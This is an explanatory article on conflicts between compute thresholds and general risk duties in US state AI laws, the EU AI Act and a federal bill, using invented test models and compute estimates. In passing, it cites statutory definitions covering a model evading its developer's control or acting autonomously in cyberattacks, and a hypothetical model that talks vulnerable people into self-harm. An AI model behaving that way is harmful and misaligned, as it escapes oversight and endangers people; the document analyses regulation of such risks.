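# Conflicts between fixed thresholds and general risk duties in AI legislation

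## What are thresholds, general duties and rules of interpretation?

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written special rules for the most powerful AI models. Most of these rules identify the models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The same laws also contain open-ended language about risk, which requires developers to assess and reduce dangers or refers to care in proportion to the harm that a developer could foresee. The operation count and the risk language usually cover the same models, but not always.

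Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A developer trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4 percent below the threshold. The developer's own tests then find that the model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer has no obligations under this law, though a duty to take care in proportion to the risk would require it to do a great deal. Another developer might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre, harmless model and would still have to file every report the law requires.

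California's legislature anticipated the first of these problems. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, opens with legislative findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In one, the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the leading edge, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

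### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train a model. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled. The number of operations a chip can perform each second would be the car's speed. The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", meaning arithmetic on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part.

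Outsiders rarely see a developer's logs, but a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate for the language models that these laws mostly concern:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, the figure in the case above. With 5 percent more text, or 42 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.008 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

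The estimate puts the 9.6 × 10^25 model 4 percent below the 10^26 threshold, a margin well within the estimate's error. It covers only the main training run, whereas the definition in California's SB 53 adds any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked; generating those attempts takes operations too. A reinforcement-learning stage that used 5 percent as many operations as the main run would push the model past 10^26. The formula also needs correcting for designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, and it ignores part of the extra work that long texts require. The estimate excludes abandoned runs, small experiments and the computing that another model uses to write artificial training text. SB 53's definition doesn't mention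 these either, so a developer close to the threshold has some room to argue about whether they count.

Lawmakers chose this measure for practical reasons. As Pistillo and colleagues explain, models trained with more compute generally perform better, a developer can estimate the total before training begins, and others can verify it afterwards. Training at this scale also costs so much that a high threshold exempts small companies and university researchers. But compute does not track every risk, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, and that there should be some way to update it. In July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that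 a handful of models met the American threshold, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Thresholds, capability tests and general risk duties

A threshold is a number in a statute that determines whether a duty applies. It can be set in computing operations, revenue or users. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, uses 45 million monthly users to identify the largest platforms. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's compute threshold for AI to that user count because both single out a few major companies.

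A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of how much its developer spent on training. The EU AI Act contains one, under the name "high-impact capabilities". Such a test could cover the pathogen model in the opening case if somebody runs the right experiments and the model performs at its full ability in them. This dependence on experiments is a weakness, because two competent laboratories can test the same model and disagree, which rarely happens with a revenue figure.

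A general risk duty is a broadly worded duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care or to assess and mitigate risk in proportion to its size. The oldest example is the law of negligence, under which people and companies can owe compensation for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The legislative findings in SB 53 and in the 2026 amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, 2026) use similar language, stating that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A finding explains why a legislature acted but does not by itself require anyone to act, so the legal weight of this sentence is open to argument. Compute can also matter under a general duty. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court in a negligence case might treat heavy use of compute as a sign that the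 developer could have foreseen harm.

The state laws also use the word "thresholds" for something other than the statutory number. They require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for managing catastrophic risk, which must define "thresholds" that the company uses to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. This requirement applies only to developers that have crossed the statutory number, so the developer of the pathogen model never has to write a framework.

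### Three jobs for a number

The simplest use of a threshold is to determine whom a law covers. The American state laws define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their duties apply to developers of these models. Neither a developer nor an attorney general can change a model's status by proving that it is harmless or dangerous.

A number can instead raise a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the law draws from a fact unless the affected party disproves it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities and so belongs to the class of models "with systemic risk", which carry extra duties. The developer may argue that the model lacks those capabilities. The European Commission may also place a model below the number in the same class by designation, a decision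 that brings a named model or company under a duty. The Act imposes lighter duties on general-purpose models that never reach 10^25, so Crowell & Moring are slightly imprecise in describing that number as the Act's threshold for regulating general-purpose models.

A number can also trigger a step, such as notifying an authority. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the federal government on their training, security and safety tests. Pistillo and colleagues identify this as the first compute threshold in operation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU number triggers a notification as well as the presumption, because a developer whose model crosses 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks.

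How much harm a badly placed threshold causes depends on its legal function. If it determines which models the statute covers, a dangerous model just below it is not covered. If it raises a presumption, the developer of a harmless model can avoid the duties, but must spend time and money on a rebuttal. If it only triggers a notice, the developer of a harmless model spends an afternoon on paperwork, while the regulator may miss an early warning about a dangerous one.

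### Rules, standards and canons

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule because the legislature set the limit in advance, and a court only has to check whether the driver exceeded it. "Drive at a safe speed" is a standard because a judge or jury must decide afterwards what speed was safe on that road in that weather. Thresholds are rules, and general risk duties are standards. A capability test falls between the two, since the statute specifies the ability that matters but leaves open what counts as proof of it.

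Rules provide certainty but misclassify some cases near the boundary. SB 53 shows how much its drafters valued that certainty. The act directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and to consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether this is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A standard would do poorly on all three criteria, but it would cover the pathogen model.

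When a rule and a standard seem to conflict, a court has to decide what the text means. It often uses canons of interpretation, which are working rules for choosing between readings. Under the specific-over-general canon, a provision about a particular matter prevails over a broader one that conflicts with it. Under another canon, courts read a list as excluding anything not on it.

Canons do not bind courts as statutes do, because most are habits that judges developed rather than laws that a legislature enacted. They rest on guesses about how careful drafters write, so they carry less weight when there is good evidence that the drafters of a given text meant something else. They can also conflict with one another. The US Supreme Court described canons as guides rather than mandatory rules in *Chickasaw Nation v. United States* (2001), where a tribe argued that a cross-reference in a gambling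 statute exempted it from certain federal taxes. Two canons favoured the tribe: courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, and they read doubtful statutes in favour of Native American tribes. The Court still ruled against the tribe, treating the cross-reference as a drafting mistake.

Legislatures sometimes write instructions about interpretation into a statute, and courts must follow them. SB 53, for example, requires courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. This gives courts limited guidance, because the stated purposes include both alerting the public to serious risks and sparing smaller companies. In the EU, the Court of Justice reads a provision's wording together with its context and purpose. It also recognizes the specific-over-general canon, usually calling it *lex specialis*.

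A savings clause in a statute leaves other duties, rights or remedies in place, as SB 53's does for duties under other law. Preemption occurs when a law from a higher level of government displaces a state or local law, such as when an act of Congress overrides a state's AI law.

### The laws and the bill

California was the first state to act. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and amendments aligning it with California's law in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law based on the same template that adds yearly outside audits.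 Some of its duties start later than others (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was introduced in the House of Representatives and referred to committee on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' 10^26 definition but sorts developers by both revenue and spending on AI. Outside verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is reworking it and that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not yet signed on to the changes. Trahan's outline of November 19 would let more protective state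 laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text is not out. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

| Instrument | Number | General duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Framework to assess and mitigate catastrophic risk; finding on proportional care | In force since January 1, 2026 |
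| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Framework to assess and mitigate catastrophic risk | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations (presumption) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Duties apply to new models since August 2, 2025 |
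| FRONTIER Act bill, as introduced | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and AI spending | Framework; for the largest developers, benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | In House committee; under revision |

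## When do a threshold and a risk duty really conflict?

Each law in the table above and the federal bill combine a numerical threshold with open-ended language about risk. A "conflict" between the threshold and that language can mean four different things, and a court would treat them differently.

### Contradiction, gap, overlap and tension with purpose

Two provisions contradict each other when obeying one means breaking the other. Suppose a statute requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish its safety tests in full, and also to prevent foreseeable misuse of its models. If one test records a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, the developer has to break one of the two duties. SB 53 avoids this conflict by letting developers redact published documents where public safety requires it.

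In a gap, the threshold excludes a dangerous model from the law, as with the pathogen model that fell 4 percent short. In an overlap, both provisions apply to the same model but require different amounts of work. A developer might file every document on the statutory list when a general duty would require more, or much less if the model is harmless. Tension with purpose arises when the text has only one plausible meaning and applying it defeats the legislature's aim. This often accompanies a gap, because exempting a dangerous model undermines a statute meant to prevent catastrophic risk.

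These thresholds rarely contradict a general risk duty, because they trigger duties without forbidding extra caution. Two provisions contradict each other only if one requires an act that the other prohibits. A developer below the threshold has no statutory duty to test its model, but it may do so, and can therefore satisfy any general duty that requires testing.

Even when a developer can obey both provisions, a court may be unable to apply both. For example, a statute might say that developers of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are not liable for harm those models cause. A developer can obey both this clause and negligence law by taking care. But if an injured person sues for negligence, the court can't both award compensation and apply the immunity. Without such a clause, the parties will argue about whether the legislature meant the threshold to free developers below it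 from further duties or only to exclude them from this statute.

Whether a court finds a conflict matters because the specific-over-general canon applies only where provisions conflict. The developer of a model the threshold does not cover would therefore want the court to find one, hoping that the threshold would prevail over the general duty. Its opponent would reply that the threshold does not address the model at all and leaves other duties in place.

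### Four invented models

The following models are test cases for the rest of the discussion. Each developer is assumed to have annual revenue above $500 million, so the revenue threshold makes no difference.

| Model | Training compute | Known facts | State laws (more than 10^26) | EU AI Act (more than 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^25 | Gives expert-level help with cyberattacks | Gap | Covered; number and risk agree |
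| B | 2 × 10^26 | Weak by current standards | Overlap and tension with purpose | The same, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| C | 6 × 10^24 | Trained efficiently from scratch; matches the most capable models | Gap | Gap, unless the Commission designates it |
| D | 3 × 10^26 | Meets every listed requirement; developer knows of a danger the list omits | Overlap | Overlap |

Model A is dangerous, but it falls outside California's law because it is 20 percent below the state's threshold. It is also at eight times the EU's threshold, which puts it in the EU's class with heavier duties.

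Model B's developer must write and publish everything the state laws require, although care in proportion to the risk would take very little effort. The developer can comply with both duties, because the duty of proportional care sets a minimum that the full paperwork exceeds, but it complains that the work is wasted.

Training Model C took about a seventeenth of the operations specified in the American threshold. Because its developer trained it from scratch, nobody can argue that operations spent on an older model should count toward its total.

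Suppose the statutory list names weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and staff at Model D's developer have found that it can talk vulnerable people into harming themselves. The dispute is whether the developer must do more than the list requires.

### Why compute drifts from capability

Among models built with similar methods, compute and ability are fairly closely correlated. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, uses this correlation to estimate a model's compute from its scores on standard tests when the developer discloses little. When Epoch tried the method on language models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But it fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and it did not use the method for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.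 The correlation is weaker when developers change how they train or run their models.

Better algorithms and better data reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that the requirement falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor lies between 2 and 50. If a certain ability needs C₀ operations today and the requirement shrinks by a factor of r each year, the time until C₁ operations are enough is

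years = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(r)

If an ability needs exactly 10^26 operations today, then at Ho's central rate a developer could reach it with Model A's 8 × 10^25 operations in about five weeks, and with Model C's 6 × 10^24 in about 15 months. Across Ho's range, the wait for Model C would be between nine months and four years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, gives a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper tracks which models reached each level of ability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the trends. Earlier research, which covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only the main training run, had put the factor at about 3. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gives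 a much smaller figure for its own work, reporting in *Kimi K3* that changes in design, training and data made that model about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

These rates are uncertain for reasons that affect Model C in particular. Ho points out that the estimates rest on few models, often with unknown compute, and that developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it equally useful elsewhere. Some improvements also help more in larger training runs. In one experiment Ho describes, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at modern scales, a developer with a small budget gains less from new methods than the leaders do, and models like C will arrive later than the formula predicts.

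Such a developer has another way to catch up, which is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities for 3 percent of its training compute. Many Chinese and open-model companies have a strong reason to try it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of its Chinese competitors, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute would give American developers a lead of about 13 months and that distillation would erase roughly half of that lead. This is a rough estimate reported second-hand, but it suggests that compute spent on one company's covered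 model can improve another company's uncovered model.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining, the main training run, has also reduced the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning techniques cut the pretraining needed for the same performance by roughly a factor of ten. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training can instead spend $20 million and $2 million. If cost tracks operations, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations would need about 2.2 × 10^25, less than a quarter of the American threshold. Operations used for reinforcement learning count under SB 53's definition,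 but there are too few of them to make up the difference. Epoch describes its factor of ten as rough and dependent on the test, and it expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

None of the laws counts the computation used to run a model. A customer can have a model reason for longer, or attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer, and either may yield results that a single quick attempt would not. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, with illustrative rather than measured figures, that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses extra computation to answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that heavy computation during use could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it, but expects that a model of GPT-4's level could not make good use of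 100,000 times its normal computation. A model's training total is largely settled by release, while its ability depends partly on how much computation customers later use. Somebody with a large budget might therefore get more dangerous help from Model A than its developer saw in testing.

### Real models near the thresholds

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a sense of scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight months apart, differ by about 8 points. The margins in the table come from Epoch AI's confidence labels and apply in both directions, so "within 10×" means the true figure could be up to ten times larger or smaller.

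| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Within 10× | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Within 3× | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Within 30× | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Within 30× | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Within 10× | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 have almost the same score, though the central estimates of their compute differ by a factor of 86. Kimi K2.5 used almost exactly as much compute as Model C, but it was not among the leading models when it came out. GPT-5.2 Pro, released a month earlier, scored higher, at 154. Model C matches the most capable models of its day, which is somewhat more than this evidence shows is possible with that much compute.

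Model B needs no such allowance. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the highest score in September 2026 was 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4 scored 19 points lower and, if its estimate is even roughly right, is well above the American threshold. GPT-4 exceeds the European threshold and DeepSeek-R1 probably does not, although DeepSeek-R1 scores far higher.

The central estimate would put GPT-5 between the two thresholds, like Model A, and therefore outside the American definition, although it was one of the best models in the world when OpenAI released it. But the estimate has a thirtyfold margin, so the true total could be anywhere from 2.2 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, to 2 × 10^27, which is far above the American one.

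A developer with little compute may also only have to wait a while before it can produce a dangerous model. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) matched the cyberattack abilities that the leading closed models had had six or seven months earlier. This is only indirect evidence about uncovered models, because some open-weight models may exceed the thresholds. But it does suggest that an ability first seen in a covered model may soon appear in an uncovered one.

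### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models above 10^25 operations. Epoch thought another 22 were below that threshold but could not rule them out. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models would probably cross it within months.

Only two models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch's reasoning allows a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, so it may fall on either side of the American threshold. Grok 4, which Epoch describes as the largest known training run, brings the total to three. The true number is almost certainly higher, because Epoch gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or the other leading models of spring 2026, and frontier training compute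 has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios for 2027 ranging from 10 to 80. Its central projection for 2030 is 235, with scenarios from 61 to 528. These match the figures Crowell & Moring cited. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a different method, dividing up the total stock of computing power, and gives 90 percent ranges of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and count publicly known models. Epoch also counts each large training run once, so a law that treated every modified version as a new model would cover more.

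A fixed threshold therefore leads to both kinds of mistake more often over time. It covers more and more models, many of them like Model B, while more efficient methods allow increasingly capable models to stay below it. The most capable models may remain covered, because leading developers tend to use efficiency gains to build stronger models.

### From capability to harm

Harm depends on who uses a model, for what, and with which safeguards, so even a perfect measure of ability would not fully measure risk. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that lawmakers fall back on technical properties such as compute because the many uses of a general-purpose model have little else in common. Those properties are easy to define and measure but are often poor indicators of the harms of a particular use, such as screening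 job applicants or drafting legal documents. The objection is weaker against laws aimed at catastrophic risk, because a model needs considerable general ability to help design a weapon, while even a very small one can discriminate against job applicants.

There is little direct evidence on how compute relates to catastrophic harm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Polls that Epoch ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the release of Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models of the year. A poll of individuals would probably miss a rare attack on a power grid or a hospital network, the kind of event these laws address. Still, the result is a reason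 not to treat a higher capability score as a measure of actual harm.

### The case for compute

A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so a company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations knows that the state laws will apply and can prepare its documents and security in advance. The company cannot test for cyberattack skills until it has a model to test, and by then staff may be using the model and thieves may have had a chance to copy it.

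Disputes about compute are also simpler to settle. Two engineers with the same training logs should arrive at nearly the same total once they agree on which operations count, whereas two laboratories could easily disagree about whether Model A's help is "expert-level". Regulators also have some ways to check the total independently. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that compute is quantifiable and detectable, that sellers can refuse to supply it, and that few companies make the chips. A training run of this size also needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide.

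However, checking compute is easy only with access to the developer's records, and the same paper says that companies do not always disclose their exact totals, or even track them. Without those records, an outsider can establish little, as Epoch's estimates show. Epoch judged that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet its published figures are higher for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) than for GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25). An attorney general who suspected that Model A had really crossed 10^26 would need the developer's logs, because estimates like these could not prove a 25 percent difference.

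Like Pistillo and colleagues, *Beyond Training* supports thresholds as a first screen, but it argues that they cannot govern what happens after training. The evidence on drift fits that view. The state laws, however, provide no further review of a model below the threshold, which is why Models A and C raise harder questions in California than in the EU.

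## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws say?

In all three state laws, the open-ended language about risk applies only to models that exceed 10^26 operations. Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed bills that went further, combining a compute threshold with a duty to keep a covered model's risk reasonable. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor signed the other after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. The resulting laws contain very little internal conflict for a court to resolve, but they leave large gaps.

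### SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047, which reached the governor in 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, developers would have had to assess whether a covered model could cause critical harm, take reasonable care to implement safeguards, and withhold the model from use if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harm meant mass casualties or $500 million in damage, according to *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model would have become responsible for it if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and took more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

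The cost test would have made the threshold move. A model had to pass both tests, so the amount of compute that brought it under the bill was

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

At $1 per 10^18 operations, the bill's two thresholds are equal, because 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price halves, 10^26 operations cost only $50 million, and the bill covers only models above 2 × 10^26. Cheaper computing would have raised the compute threshold even as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to produce a dangerous ability.

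An earlier version of the California bill dealt with efficient models directly. Its definition had a second test, which covered any model with enough training compute to match, on common benchmarks, what 10^26 operations could produce in 2024. Model C would probably have qualified, as would many unremarkable models by now, because the standard stayed fixed at 2024 performance. The June 5 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) deleted this test. Under that draft, Model B's developer could still have claimed an exemption by giving reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Neither provision was in the bill that the governor received.

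In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialized models below the bill's threshold might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so, and that the bill would then give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that a large model would carry strict duties even when it performed the most basic functions. He criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

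A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure. His first objection applies fully to SB 53, because Models A and C remain outside it. His second objection is much weaker because the duties are lighter. An analysis by the California Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with transparency as its main tool. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold now has to produce some documents. Under SB 1047, it might also have had to defend its decision to release the model.

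### The definitions in SB 53

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or started to. The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates. Legislators added a revenue test while the bill was pending, to avoid overburdening startups. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, the figure was originally $100 million.

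The threshold is also part of the definition of risk in SB 53's main chapter. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The framework's duties to assess and mitigate catastrophic risk therefore cover only models above the threshold. Even if Model A could help to kill a thousand people, it would pose no "catastrophic risk" under that chapter. A lawyer cannot use this general duty to argue against the threshold, because the threshold helps define the duty.

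The incident must also be of a listed type, in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Expert help is enough for weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful oversight, so a model that coaches a human hacker seems to fall outside the definition. Model A is known for such coaching, so its developer could argue, even after crossing the 10^26 threshold, that this danger is not a catastrophic risk. The attorney general would answer that a user who names a target and leaves the rest to the model is not meaningfully overseeing it.

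The developer's later training counts toward the total, so Model A would come under the act if its developer added slightly more than 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, even after release.

This rule is hard to apply when one company modifies another's model. Suppose Model A's developer lets anybody download it, and another company spends 3 × 10^25 operations improving it. The improved model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, so it looks like a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and the second company has used less than a third of it. On that reading, the model has no frontier developer, and nobody owes any duties for it. The attorney general could reply that the act counts the original run toward the total, whoever carried it out. SB 1047 would have avoided this dispute because it set a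 separate threshold for fine-tuning. New York has since copied California's definition almost word for word, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether it covers them.

### The framework duty

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. The topics include the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of outside evaluators, the response to incidents and the risks of using a model inside the company. In the framework, the developer must set its own capability thresholds and describe how it assesses models against them and applies mitigations based on the results.

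These thresholds are capability tests, but the act lets each developer decide where to set them. One developer might restrict a model as soon as it helps a biology student with any difficult step in making a pathogen, while another might wait until the model can guide a beginner through all of the difficult steps. Both could publish frameworks that cover every required topic. The state can fine either company up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework, so the more cautious company has more commitments it can be fined for breaking.

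A state lawyer might challenge a very lax framework by arguing that the act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document with no serious mitigation does not qualify. The argument has some support in the text, because the act penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document. But the act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Under SB 1047's standard of reasonable care, a court could at least have compared the company with a careful competitor.

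SB 53's other duties depend partly on the developer's size. Every frontier developer must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

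### Provisions that reach below the threshold

SB 53 does mention less heavily trained models. Its section on incidents says that a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. Read literally, this provision has no effect, because the act defines critical safety incidents as events involving frontier models. A court would probably take it to mean incidents of the same kind involving other foundation models. The provision also applies only to frontier developers, so it doesn't cover a company whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

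The whistleblower chapter that SB 53 added to the state's Labor Code is broader, because it defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, with no numerical threshold. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from such a risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes safety testers but not salespeople.

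If the company has also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects a tester who has reasonable cause to believe that Model A could carry out a catastrophic attack unsupervised. If Model A is the company's largest model, the company is not a frontier developer, and the tester must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even when the chapter protects a tester who reports the danger to the attorney general, SB 53 does not require anybody to reduce it.

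### New York's two versions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before deploying one, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol and implement appropriate safeguards against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it could not deploy the model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a type of weapon California lists or by the model's autonomous criminal conduct.

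This version did contain a conflict between detailed duties and an open standard. A developer could have written a thorough protocol, run every test in it, published what the act required and released the model. The attorney general could still have argued that the remaining risk was unreasonable and sought an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million. The developer would have replied that it had done everything the legislature listed as responsible conduct. The bill gave courts no rule for deciding between these arguments. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion over what counted as unreasonable.

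Hochul similarly objected, in a signing memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise was a second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which she signed on March 27, 2026. It replaced the original article with one based on SB 53. The new article omits the bar on risky deployment and the separate duty to implement appropriate safeguards, so a developer no longer has to show that the remaining risk is reasonable.

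The bar applied only to frontier models, so it had never conflicted with the compute threshold, and the amendment had no such conflict to resolve. A developer could release a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations as freely under the old text as under the new one.

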